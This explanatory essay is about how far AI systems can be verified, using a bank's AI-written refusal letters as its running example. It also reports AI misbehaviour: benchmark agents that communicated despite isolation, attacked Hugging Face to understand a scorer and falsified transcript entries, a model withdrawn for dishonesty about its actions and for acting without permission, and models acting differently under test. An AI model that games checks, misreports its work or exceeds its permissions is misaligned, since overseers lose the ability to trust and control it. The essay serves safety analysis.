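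| Parameter | True reasons | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the norm | Regulation B | The bank's own policy |
| Condition | The letter names exactly the two largest shortfalls, leaving out any factor without a shortfall | The lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's |
| Facts needed | The applicant's points on each factor, and the averages of those who barely passed, from the scoring model in use that day | Every decision, and each applicant's group, which the bank collects or estimates lawfully |
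| Inputs | All applications that the bank refuses because of their score | All completed applications |
| Groups | Applicants who receive letters in English, and those who receive them in Spanish | Men and women; applicants under 30 and older ones |
| Period | Each quarter, and separately the three weeks after any retraining | The last four quarters together |
| Hostile users | A separate test with hidden instructions, with at most 5% false letters | No separate test |
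| Model or whole system | The letter as the applicant receives it | The final decision, including any change by a loan officer |
| Threshold | At most 2% false letters in each language | At least 0.80 for each comparison |
| Limit for severe errors | At most 1 letter in 1,000 with an invented reason | None |
| Smallest group judged | 200 letters; below that, staff check every letter | 200 applications; below that, the bank reports the ratio without a verdict |
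| Exceptions | Reasons that the law forbids the bank to disclose | None |
| After a failure | A corrected letter within ten days of discovering the error | A review of the scoring factors within 30 days |
| Order of priority | Below legal prohibitions, above the approval ratio and credit losses | Below legal duties and true reasons, above credit losses |
| Measured without a limit | Number of omitted reasons | Precision and false-positive rate for each group |

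## How far anyone can show that a system meets a criterion

The bank still has to show that its system does what the specification sheet requires, and how hard this is depends on the claim. To show that the refused applicant's letter is true, a program only has to compare the two stated reasons with the record of her scores. To show that at most 2 per cent of letters are false, the bank needs a sample and some statistics. To show that no application could lead to a false letter, it needs a proof that covers every possible application.

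These claims are easy to confuse. A vendor might tell the bank that nobody can guarantee an AI system's behaviour. That may be true across every possible application, but it is no reason to skip checking the applicant's letter.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to rule out such guarantees. Some properties of a program, such as never sending a false letter, depend only on what the program does, not on how it is written. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

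If a checker could always determine whether a program would ever send a false letter, it could also determine whether a program finishes. For any program P that sends no letters, we could write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, sends a false letter. Checking the new program for false letters would then show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

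The theorem applies only to behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that questions about a machine's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, remain decidable. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, including those written to defeat it, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. An engineer who wants a proof can therefore write a simple program. For example, a few lines of software that copy the two largest shortfalls into a letter are simple enough to prove correct.

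Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A deployed language model can read only a limited amount of text and calculates with limited precision, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and in principle someone could test them all. There are too many to test in practice, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are twenty words or fragments long.

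Melo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can avoid undecidability by restricting advanced AI to finite systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes only one fixed system decidable at a time. An AI system that rewrites itself could become any of infinitely many others, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This objection is important for self-modifying systems but matters little for the bank, which can check each new version of its software before using it.

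### Proofs about one neural network

With a fixed neural network, the obstacle is time. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 2 and calculates:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

We can prove that the result never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs by checking two cases. ReLU(x) always equals x, because x is never negative. If x is at most 1, ReLU(x − 1) equals 0, so the result is x, which is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, ReLU(x − 1) equals x − 1, so the result is x − (x − 1) = 1.

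*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats every ReLU as a choice between two cases may end up considering all the combinations. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. But typical problems may be easier than the worst case. The paper's method delays splitting a ReLU into cases for as long as possible, and in experiments it could ignore many ReLUs completely, as we could with ReLU(x) above.

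"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, it proves that a network would always report no conflict if another aircraft was far enough away, and never if the other aircraft was close and on a collision course. Earlier methods could handle only networks about a tenth as large.

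A bank could use such a method on a small scoring model, for instance to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if nothing else changes. The language model that writes the letters is much harder to verify, partly because it may have billions of parameters. Also, the properties that Katz and colleagues proved were inequalities between quantities such as distance and speed, and nobody has a similar inequality for whether a paragraph is misleading.

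Faster methods track only the range in which each number must lie. In the tiny network, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove that the result is at most 1, because the method ignores that both units receive the same x. For inputs from 0 to 1, ReLU(x − 1) is always 0 and the proof succeeds. The fast method therefore proves the bound for half the inputs and gives no answer for the rest.

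### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verification procedure can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three, at least when alignment requires correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs. A sound procedure never approves a misaligned system, a complete procedure never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable procedure has a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the system.

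Splitting a network into cases is sound (it approves only systems that meet the criterion) and complete (it approves every system that does), but it can take far too long. Tracking ranges of values is sound and tractable, but it fails to approve some systems that meet the criterion. A procedure that approves every system is complete and tractable, but it is worthless because it also approves systems that don't meet the criterion.

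Part of the argument relies on Rice's theorem and the result of Katz and colleagues. The rest is about testing, which Agarwal illustrates with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05.

A classifier whose θ is 0.04 is aligned, and one whose θ is 0.06 is not. They disagree only about inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the answer 1 every time from both, so it must give both the same verdict. If it approves both, it isn't sound, and if it rejects both, it isn't complete.

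More tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. However a verifier places n tests, they leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject all systems in the aligned half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. That minimum is 0.05 for 9 tests and 0.0005 for 999.

The example is less discouraging if the verifier knows that the limit is 0.05, because it can then test x = 0.05. If the classifier answers 1, θ must be below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned. The verifier would wrongly reject an aligned classifier only if its θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's calculation assumes that the boundary lies somewhere the verifier did not test, but a formal criterion fixes the boundary in advance.

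The verifier could also read the system's weights, θ, directly. Agarwal's argument about testing assumes that a fast verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs, but the range method uses a network's weights to cover infinitely many inputs at once. Agarwal uses this method in an experiment on a small network that should output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain region. The method certified at most 49 per cent of the region, which Agarwal presents as confirmation of the trilemma. But the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case the method was right not to certify the whole region.

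The trilemma also requires an open-ended range of inputs, but most of the bank's application form consists of boxes for numbers with a fixed number of digits. If the form also lets applicants upload references, the range becomes enormous again. The trilemma requires certainty as well, but Agarwal accepts that statistical testing becomes possible if the verifier may approve a misaligned system with some small probability. Such testing is enough to check a limit of 2 per cent false letters. Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed limits, so the obstacle for these models is the difficulty of verifying large networks.

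Nobody should expect a fast procedure that gives a certain and correct verdict on every large language model over all its inputs. Agarwal sensibly concludes that anyone who claims an AI system is safe should state which of the three qualities they gave up and which inputs the claim covers. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts that this figure accurately describes OpenAI's tests, but it guarantees nothing about how GPT-4 responds to other requests.

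### What a clean test record shows

For a limit on the share of false letters, the bank can test a random sample. Suppose the system fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

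(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 letters all pass, the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, all 300 letters would pass no more than about 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 per cent is a different number because it also depends on what the bank knew before the test.

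If one letter in the sample fails, the calculation is similar, with about 4.7 in place of 3. The table shows how many letters the bank would need to test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Letters needed if none fails | Letters needed if one fails | Time to send the smaller number, at 10,000 refusals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | about 150 | about 240 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 4 months |
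| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | 30 years |

Testing therefore works well for checking the bank's limit of 2 per cent but poorly for establishing that failures are extremely rare. Testing against the limit of one catastrophic aircraft failure in a billion flight hours would require three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

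*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without an intervention. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

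The rule also fails if testers repeat the test until they get the result they want. Suppose 2 per cent of the bank's letters are false and its staff test 150 at a time. Each batch has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no false letters, so after 14 batches the staff have about an even chance of having had at least one such batch. If they report only that batch, the calculation is invalid. Generating a thousand slightly different versions of each of 300 applications would not help either, because the resulting 300,000 letters would not be independent trials. Letters for versions of the same application would tend to fail together.

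Even a properly run test applies only to the population it sampled. Suppose the system writes false letters to 0.1 per cent of salaried applicants and 5 per cent of self-employed ones. If 2 per cent of the people in the test are self-employed, the overall failure rate is about 0.2 per cent. If the bank then starts advertising to small businesses and 40 per cent of those it refuses are self-employed, the rate rises to about 2.1 per cent, which is over the limit. The software is the same, but the mix of applicants has changed. The bank could have predicted the rise if it had separately tested enough letters to self-employed people.

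The same thing could happen to the self-driving car. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people might drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, so the million miles would no longer represent the conditions on the road.

A new model voids the result more directly, because the tested letters came from the old one. The 3/n rule doesn't justify assuming that a small update changes little, so the bank needs to run new trials, including when a vendor updates a language model that the bank rents.

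Hostile users cause a different problem because they don't choose inputs at random. If one wording in a million defeats a safeguard, random tests will probably miss it, but a hostile user can search for it and then reuse it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of detailed evaluation.

The inference is weaker still if a system behaves differently under test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a system's behaviour can depend on signs of testing, passing a finite set of tests cannot distinguish an aligned system from one that complies only when those signs are present. Such tests can still find violations and put an upper bound on how often they occur under the tested conditions. The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by sampling letters it has already sent to real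 applicants.

### Checking each output before it takes effect

If the bank can inspect every letter before sending it, it doesn't have to predict what the language model will write. A runtime check evaluates the condition φ(x, y, c) for one application, one letter and one set of scores, and holds the letter back if the condition is false. If the check is correct and no letter can bypass it, every letter the bank sends meets the condition, even if half the model's drafts fail it.

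This lets the bank make a claim about all its letters without proving anything about the language model. The proof need only cover the checking program, which can be short. The bank must also control its outgoing mail, and the checking program must read the points from the scoring model currently in use.

A comparison with stored scores should rarely block a true letter, provided that ordinary software inserts the reasons from a list. Checking a norm such as "letters must not mislead" will block more good letters, because the checker has to interpret prose and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts are misleading, and the checker catches 90 of them but also blocks 5 per cent of the 9,900 good ones. Staff then receive 585 blocked letters, of which 495 (85 per cent) are fine. If the bank makes the checker stricter, so that it catches 98 misleading drafts but blocks 15 per cent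 of the good ones, staff receive 1,583 letters.

As the model improves, the checker blocks more good letters for each misleading one it catches. If only 10 drafts in 10,000 are misleading and the original checker catches 9, it still blocks about 500 good letters, more than 55 for each misleading one. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with almost every letter may stop reading carefully.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 conference participants discussed. It describes how companies filter a chatbot's answers with a classifier for unsafe text, and lists identifying risky users with few false alarms as a problem that needs more research.

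A second checker can reduce the number of missed violations. If each checker misses 1 in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same violation 1 time in 10,000. But two language models may well misread the same ambiguous sentence, so the improvement could be much smaller. The second checker will also usually block some good letters that the first would have let through.

Blocking an output is safe only if something else can take its place. The bank can send a standard letter whose reasons come directly from the scores. A self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

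Checking outputs one at a time cannot enforce the approval ratio or differential privacy, because neither is a condition on a single output. The bank could keep a running total and block any refusal that would take the ratio below 0.80. But it would then be approving or refusing people because of their group and the order in which they applied, which may be unlawful discrimination.

A check with a memory can enforce many conditions on sequences, such as the bank's rule about asking for a missing document fourteen days before a refusal, as long as a record can show that the condition was broken. A record can show that the bank failed to send a correction within ten days, but not that it failed to send one "eventually", since the bank can always claim that it will send one later. Song and colleagues also mention harmful tasks that people have split into harmless-looking parts, which are harder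 to catch because doing so requires knowing what the parts could add up to.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Checking the bank's letter can establish what it contains, but not what the applicant will do after reading it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want guarantees about such consequences. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

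Suppose the bank wanted to ensure that its letters did not drive people to take out loans with ruinous interest rates. The world model would have to predict how applicants respond to different letters. The specification might allow at most one applicant in 1,000 to take out such a loan because of the letter. The verifier would have to show that the system stayed within this limit for every kind of applicant in the model.

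Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. For verifiers, the scale runs from informal tests up to a proof that people can read and check. They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier sets a reliable limit on the probability of failure, or at least shows how much of the range of possible behaviour it hasn't covered.

Their examples vary widely in difficulty. One is an AI system that translates software from one programming language to another and proves that the new program does the same as the old. Its world model only has to describe the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A much harder example is an AI system that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. It would need a model of the climate and a definition of a healthy ecosystem.

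Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1 per cent per step, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. A proof can therefore quickly lose its value over a long period.

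They also argue that an AI system could be dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would suggest that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because humans might be unable to understand or check the AI system's model, and because finding one way to cause harm is often easier than ruling out all of them. Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them.

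Writing the specification is as difficult as building the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help to draft and criticise specifications. Most approaches do need such a statement, but that doesn't make it easier to write. AI assistance could help, provided that someone who understands the norm reviews the result.

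Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing methods could not provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. The committee that planned their document included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the conclusion did not come from opponents of that approach.

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded the best-known attempt to apply the approach, a programme called Safeguarded AI that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

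The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. He later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

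In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. She considers early international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between facilities such as power stations and water systems.

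This goal is more modest than guaranteeing the behaviour of a general AI system, but more realistic. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified software, including software on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Proving software correct has taken much more work as systems get larger, and she hopes AI can now do most of it. A small, trusted program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them. The bank could likewise have an AI system write its letter-checking software, together with a proof that the software never passes a letter whose reasons differ from the two largest shortfalls.

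Ammann stresses that people would still have to examine the specifications and assumptions closely, because a proof cannot correct a mistake in them. She also notes that anyone who relies on someone else's proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system they have. If the bank bought its letter checker from a vendor, it would need evidence that the version on its servers was the one the vendor had verified.

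## What a formal criterion still needs from an organisation

Suppose the vendor supplies that evidence, and the bank now has a verified program that compares every letter with the applicant's points before it is sent. A director proposes abolishing the review board and the risk register, arguing that the bank needed them only while nobody could check the letters directly. She is partly right, because the board's opinion on whether a letter names the two largest shortfalls is now worth little when the program checks this better than a committee could.

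But the program relies on people to choose its formula and store the scores it uses. It cannot show whether the formula still captures what the norm requires, and it does not help an applicant who received a false letter before the bank installed it.

### Who may set the limit

The bank allows false reasons in up to 2 per cent of its letters. The program would run just as well with a limit of 5 per cent, so the limit's authority comes from whoever adopted it. Regulation B binds the bank because a federal agency issued it under a statute, but the approval ratio binds the bank's staff only if someone with the power to commit the bank adopted it. The error limit restrains nobody if the head of lending can raise it to 3 per cent on the last day of a bad quarter.

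AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a set threshold, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and on other evaluations.

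OpenAI holds that society should set the limits on these systems, but its proposal does not say who would enforce them or what role governments would play. A fair procedure can give people with different values a reason to accept the same limit, but somebody has to run it. Outsiders also cannot verify the metric, because the perplexity values OpenAI has published for its models come from its internal code. InfoCom adds that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

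### An exact test that rejects correct answers

Even a limit with full authority behind it may measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to compare their models. Each comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. A model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which counts as a solution only if it passes every hidden test.

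The tests for each problem are a formal criterion, since anyone who runs them should get the same verdict. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that at least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent) had flaws serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible, even for an expert.

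In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults, so models that correctly repaired only the described fault failed.

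OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model often failed them. Bad tests are most likely to turn up among such problems, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

The benchmark's flawed tests failed good fixes, but some models passed those tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't mention. The model had learned of the parameter from the project's release notes.

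The bank's letter checker could go wrong in similar ways. It would be too narrow if it accepted only one wording of each reason, and too wide if it blocked truthful letters for lacking a paragraph on how to complain. The formula also fails to handle ties. If an applicant is 8 points short on credit history and 5 points short on both debt and length of residence, two pairs of shortfalls tie for largest. The software will pick one pair and reject a letter that names the other, even though that letter is equally true.

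The bank can find such faults only if people read a sample of the blocked letters and judge them against the norm, without relying on the formula. They should check some approved letters the same way. OpenAI needed several large rounds of expert review to find the flaws in its benchmark.

### Goodhart's law and the attack on Hugging Face

A criterion can also stop being valid because people use it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but **Goodhart's law** now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure tracks a goal under the conditions in which the two were first observed together. Once people are rewarded for the number, they look for ways to change it, including ways that do nothing for the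 goal.

Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people in a year and 300 of the letters are false, or 3 per cent, which is over the limit. Of the people refused, 500 have complicated finances, and 200 of them received false letters. The head of lending will lose her bonus if the system fails. Her staff could correct the letters, or they could record those 500 applications as "withdrawn by the applicant", so that no refusal letter is due. That would leave 100 false letters out of 9,500, or about 1.1 per cent. The system would then pass without any letter having improved, and 500 people would get no reasons for their refusal.

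AI systems can also try to game a measure. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with an automated scorer, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder, relying on OpenAI's early account, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

A later investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.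 It grew out of joint projects to find a general way to get passing scores.

METR also found that many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so a fault in the benchmark's validation helped to produce the gaming. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. An auditor who trusted those transcripts would have had a slightly false picture of what the agents did.

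The evidence about motive is good but not conclusive. It comes from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

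Whoever gains from passing the bank's test should not control it, even though the model that writes the bank's letters is very unlikely to attack anybody. Someone outside the lending department should draw the sample and decide which applications count as refusals, and neither the language model nor the lending staff should be able to edit the stored scores.

### When the criterion goes out of date

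When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, and OpenAI then audited it for flaws too. OpenAI therefore still had checking to do after it replaced the benchmark.

Sometimes an organisation discovers that it had no test for a failure that mattered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring some access. The company noticed the gap only because people were watching how the model behaved in use.

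It is better to decide in advance what will trigger a review. Zietsman describes the rules in DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools for building and checking aircraft software. Under these rules, the burden of proof is always on the company. A tool keeps its approval if neither it nor its environment has changed. If only the environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, it needs a new approval, and an analysis of the change determines how much of the earlier work still counts.

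Under similar rules, the bank would need a new approval whenever it altered the code of its letter checker. Retraining the scoring model would change only the checker's surroundings, but the bank would still have to show that the checker was reading the new model's points. Zietsman looked for expiry conditions of this kind in 34 files of instructions and policies for AI systems and found none. He designed the scoring scale himself, but this result barely depends on it, because it is fairly easy to see whether a file contains an expiry condition.

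### Acting on failures and compensating people

When the system fails a test, someone has to decide what happens next. Suppose the quarterly test finds false reasons in 2.6 per cent of letters. The bank could switch to standard letters, stop refusing people until it has found the fault, or carry on while engineers investigate. Each option has drawbacks for somebody. If nobody on duty has the authority to stop the letters, the bank will carry on by default.

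OpenAI faced such a decision with its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less reliably honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as one it held back to meet its safety standards. The test results were a reason to cancel, but a company under more commercial pressure might have released the model with the same scores.

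An organisation also has to find out why a failure happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The bank would need to find out whether the false letters came from the scoring model, the language model or the printing template, because each has a different remedy.

Compensation requires another kind of judgement. Suppose an applicant's letter wrongly blamed her short credit history when the real problem was her debt. She waited six months, applied again, and was refused because she was still too far in debt. She then borrowed $10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate 6 percentage points higher, which adds up to $600 a year in interest. The letter checker can establish that her letter was false, but not whether she would have paid off her debt if she had known the real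 reason, or how much of the extra interest the bank owes her.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows applicants to sue for their actual losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages, so in some cases a court will answer these questions. Most people who receive a false letter will never learn that it was false, so the bank must look for them, tell them and have a procedure for claims.

### Systems that pass separately and fail together

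So far the bank has had one system to test. Suppose it also has a fraud filter and an income check, and that an applicant must get through both before the scoring model sees her application. At each of the three stages, the share of women who get through is 90 per cent of the share of men, counting only the people who reach that stage. Each system therefore has a ratio of 0.90 and passes the bank's limit of 0.80. The ratio for all three together is:

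0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves by counterexample that systems can pass every local check and still break a rule about their combined results. The three researchers work at the bank Santander, but the paper does not represent its views. In the example, two groups are equally creditworthy, but one has thin credit files, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate and then applies the same cut-off to everyone.

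For example, two applicants may both deserve 70 points. The one with a full file loses 3 points for uncertainty and the one with a thin file loses 7, leaving them with 67 and 63. If the cut-off is 65, only the applicant with the full file gets a loan. The local check tests whether people with the same final score get the same decision. They always do, so every system passes, even though people with thin files get fewer loans.

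In a simulation of 200 such systems over 400 steps, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, about eight times the set limit, although no system violated the local check. With an added monitor that tracked the overall gap and could restrict the systems responsible, the gap stayed at about 0.05.

This evidence comes from argument and simulation, not from measurements in a real bank. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the size of the effect will not carry over to practice. Much of the growth is built into the simulation, which makes the systems more averse to uncertainty as it runs. The counterexample would also work with a single lending system, so it is mainly evidence that the local check was too weak. But it still refutes the idea that a bank can test each part and assume that the whole complies.

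A formal criterion would detect both this gap and the one in the three-stage example if the bank applied it to final decisions. But the fraud, income and scoring teams could each report a pass, and none of them would be responsible for the product of the three ratios. The Santander researchers propose tracing each collective result to a named person, though they concede that an institution could adopt all their paperwork without the substance.

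### An assurance case for the letters

Engineers in dangerous industries have a way of combining test results with the judgements around them. An **assurance case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It is called a safety case if the claim is about safety, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define that as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A short one for the bank's letters might look like this:

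| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The refusal letters from April to June 2027 were accurate enough for the bank to keep using the system. |
| Criterion | In each language, at most 2% of letters give false reasons, as the specification sheet defines them. |
| Evidence | Two readers from outside the lending department compared a random 500 of the 2,250 English letters with the stored points and found 3 false ones. They read all 250 Spanish letters and found 4. |
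| Assumptions | The stored points came from the scoring model in use that day. No refusal letter left the bank by another route. Naming the two largest shortfalls gives applicants the true reasons. |
| Responsible person | The head of consumer lending, who can stop the letters and must approve the case again after a change to either model. |

The evidence supports the criterion. For the English letters, 3 failures in 500 put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The readers checked all the Spanish letters and found an error rate of 1.6 per cent, so no such estimate is necessary for them.

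To get from the criterion to the claim, the bank needs an argument that 2 per cent is acceptable. It might argue that it corrects every false letter within ten days of discovering the error, but a critic could reply that it discovers only the errors in its samples. The bank also needs evidence for its assumptions. If the stored points came from an old version of the scoring model, the readers compared the letters with the wrong numbers and their results are useless. The bank's change log is a governance record that cannot show that any letter was true, but it is evidence about which version of the model produced the points.

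The main danger is that whoever writes the case wants the system to pass. The bank can reduce it by asking someone else to look for flaws in the case, starting with the assumptions.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators have required both tests and records of the process for decades. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Zietsman takes requirements tracing as his model. At level A, this tracing passes through two layers of software requirements and includes the code. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault even if it works.

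The evidence includes test results, reviews, analyses and records of how the engineers worked. Someone who didn't produce the evidence must review it. It must also demonstrate the property in question, so test reports aren't enough if the tests covered the wrong conditions.

The bank could meet much of this standard for the ordinary software that inserts the reasons, but not for the language model. Zietsman quotes the European aviation regulator, which calls the link between requirements and implementation in machine-learning systems "statistical rather than deterministic". A new aviation standard for AI, ED-324, was still in development when he wrote.

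ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why an assurance case should list its assumptions. Engineers can verify that a neural network gives the same advice as a reference table for every possible input. But the table assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the approaching aircraft cooperates. If a sensor fails, the proof about the network is still correct, but it no longer shows that the aircraft is safe.

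### Safety cases before training

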